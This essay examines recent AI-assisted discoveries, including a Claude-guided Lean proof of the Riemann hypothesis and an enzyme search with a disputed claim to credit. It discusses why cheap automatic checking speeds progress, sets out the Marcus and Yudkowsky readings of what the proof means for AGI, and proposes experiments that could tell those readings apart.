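The search also led to a dispute about credit, which CNN covered in *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026). Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did his doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said the discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse anyone of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had directed the search more than Anthropic suggested. Anthropic replied that it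 does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them, as The New York Times reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026).

If Mestre is right about human direction, this case resembles the Riemann proof more than the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, because someone's good idea of where to look may have made an enormous search worthwhile. Either way, the main difference from mathematics is that, while a finished proof settles its question, a new enzyme system found in a database still has to be tested in a laboratory.

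Theoretical physics falls between the two. VentureBeat describes a paper in which the physicist Venkatesa Chandrasekaran, who also works at OpenAI, used GPT-6 Astra to develop a quantum theory of gravity. The work took roughly 400 million tokens. Physicists dispute the theory, and even if its mathematics is correct, gravity may not behave as it predicts.

### Why cheap checking matters

An unreliable problem-solver is much more useful when a computer can check its answers. If a model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in 3,000 attempts is 1 − 0.999^3000, or 95 per cent. If a computer can check an attempt in a minute, checking all 3,000 will take about two days. If each check is an experiment that takes a week, and a laboratory can run ten at once, checking them all will take nearly six years.

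The check also has to be accurate. If one answer in a thousand is good and a test wrongly accepts 1 per cent of the bad ones, about ten bad answers will pass for every good one. Biologists often have to use tests like this. The proof checker Lean accepts a false proof only if its checking program has a bug, and independently written checkers make such a bug very unlikely to go unnoticed.

Accuracy matters even more in long arguments. The Riemann proof depends on 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and smaller results). If Claude had made one mistake in every million declarations, and nothing had caught these mistakes, a proof of that length would have had just a 23 per cent chance of being free of errors. With Lean, the model can find each mistake as it goes and try again.

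Because automatic checking also makes training easier, AI gets more practice in these fields as well as more attempts.

Lean can't check everything that matters, even in mathematics. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, lists four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard asks about AI-written proofs. Software can check whether the code compiles, whether it proves the theorem it states, and whether it exploits a bug in Lean. The fourth question, whether the formal statement means what mathematicians think it means, takes judgement. This was easy to answer for the Riemann hypothesis because Lean's main library already contained an agreed statement. For the Exponential Time Hypothesis, Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic used AI models to compare the Lean proof with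 the printed one.

Software also cannot check whether a result is worth having. The physicist Matthew Schwartz worked with Claude to build tools for exact calculations, and Claude found uses for them in ecology, population genetics and about a dozen other fields. In *Claude-shaped science*, Schwartz (2026) describes these connections as often correct but scientifically unremarkable until experts steered the work towards questions their fields cared about. A famous conjecture avoids this problem because mathematicians have already decided that it matters.

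Easy checking can't fully explain the progress in mathematics, though. Lean existed for years before any AI could prove a major conjecture with it. A checker only rejects bad attempts, so it's of little use unless the model has a reasonable chance of producing a good one. There are far too many possible proofs to search blindly, so the models had to get much better at choosing what to try.

### What a human guide shows about AGI

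In *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!*, Marcus (2026) calls the proof "truly, genuinely amazing" but argues that people are wrong to conclude from it that AGI has arrived, because Claude needed a brilliant mathematician to guide it. He adds that the work relied on Lean and on a library of over two million lines of formal mathematics that hundreds or perhaps thousands of people had built, and that medicine, business and robotics have nothing comparable. He compares the proof to Deep Blue's 1997 victory over the chess champion Garry Kasparov, which was astonishing but led to little outside chess.

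Marcus gives the proof's length as 250,000 pages, a figure from Alpöge's announcement. But *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge later admitted the figure was a joke and that the real length was about 60,000 pages. Marcus also wrote that, as far as he had heard, the proof had introduced no new techniques. Alpöge's account of the theta lifts suggests otherwise, but mathematicians will need time to work out what is new.

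The comparison with Deep Blue is also limited because Deep Blue could only play chess, whereas Claude models have found an algorithm for 3-SAT, searched for enzymes and written ordinary software. No one rebuilt them from scratch for each task. Marcus can still reply that such models do best where a computer can check the answer, and that such work is a much smaller part of human work than it seems.

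Marcus is right that AGI has not arrived if AGI must do nearly all the cognitive work people can do. But Claude's need for a guide is weak evidence for that conclusion. No human had proved the Riemann hypothesis in 167 years, with or without help, so failing to prove it without help would not put an AI below human level. Marcus would have a stronger argument if he could show that Claude is generally worse than people at choosing a promising direction and recognising when to change it, which is what Alpöge contributed. The refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis is evidence against such a weakness, at least for some problems.

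Yudkowsky reads the proof very differently. Mowshowitz quotes him as saying that the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test", which unfortunately includes improving AI. He also notes that people had named the Riemann hypothesis in advance, more often than any other result, as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. This is his answer to a common doubt about AI's successes in mathematics, that AI companies could simply report whichever of the thousands of open problems happen to be easy for AI.

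This makes selection a less convincing explanation but doesn't rule it out, because people had named other problems too, and the best known, whether P equals NP, is still open. Yudkowsky's claim is also narrower than it may sound, since "anything you can definitely test" covers a great deal of software and some AI research, but not most of what managers, doctors or historians do. He and Marcus partly agree on this point. They disagree about how much AI could do with testable work alone, because an AI that excelled at improving AI might soon acquire the abilities it lacked.

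Williams leaves open whether the proof means that AI is close to superintelligence or that we live in a strange world where AI solves the hardest problems in mathematics but struggles to plan a wedding.

### Observations that would tell the readings apart

Researchers could test how much a guide matters by giving the same model the same amount of computation on each of a group of open problems, and varying whether it gets help from an expert in the field, a mathematician from another field, or nobody. If the model solved nearly as many problems alone, Alpöge mostly saved time. If it solved few without an expert, Marcus would have good evidence that the models lack something important. Claude's failure in August doesn't settle this, because the model, the computation and the earlier results it could build on may all have differed.

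Researchers could also test a model without a proof checker. Many areas of mathematics have little or no formal library, and there they could ask the model to write ordinary proofs for experts to grade. If its success rate falls only a little, it has learned to judge its own arguments. A sharp drop would suggest that it depends on an external checker to catch its mistakes.

Slow experiments hold back everyone in laboratory science, so slow progress in biology would be poor evidence that AI lacks generality. A fairer test would give an AI system and a team of biologists the same number of experiments, perhaps a hundred, and see who learned more. A small version of this test could use the enzyme system, with Claude and several experts each publishing a prediction of what it does before anyone runs the experiments. One case would prove little, but a few hundred proteins whose function is unknown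 would show whether AI can make good judgements about living things when it can't check its answers first.

Schwartz's experience suggests also watching whether models begin, without being steered, to pick questions that specialists in many fields find important. They would then have taken over part of the work that people still did for both the Riemann proof and his toolkit. If models instead keep producing correct results that nobody wanted, the world before AGI could have a vast supply of answers and still depend on people to decide what to ask.
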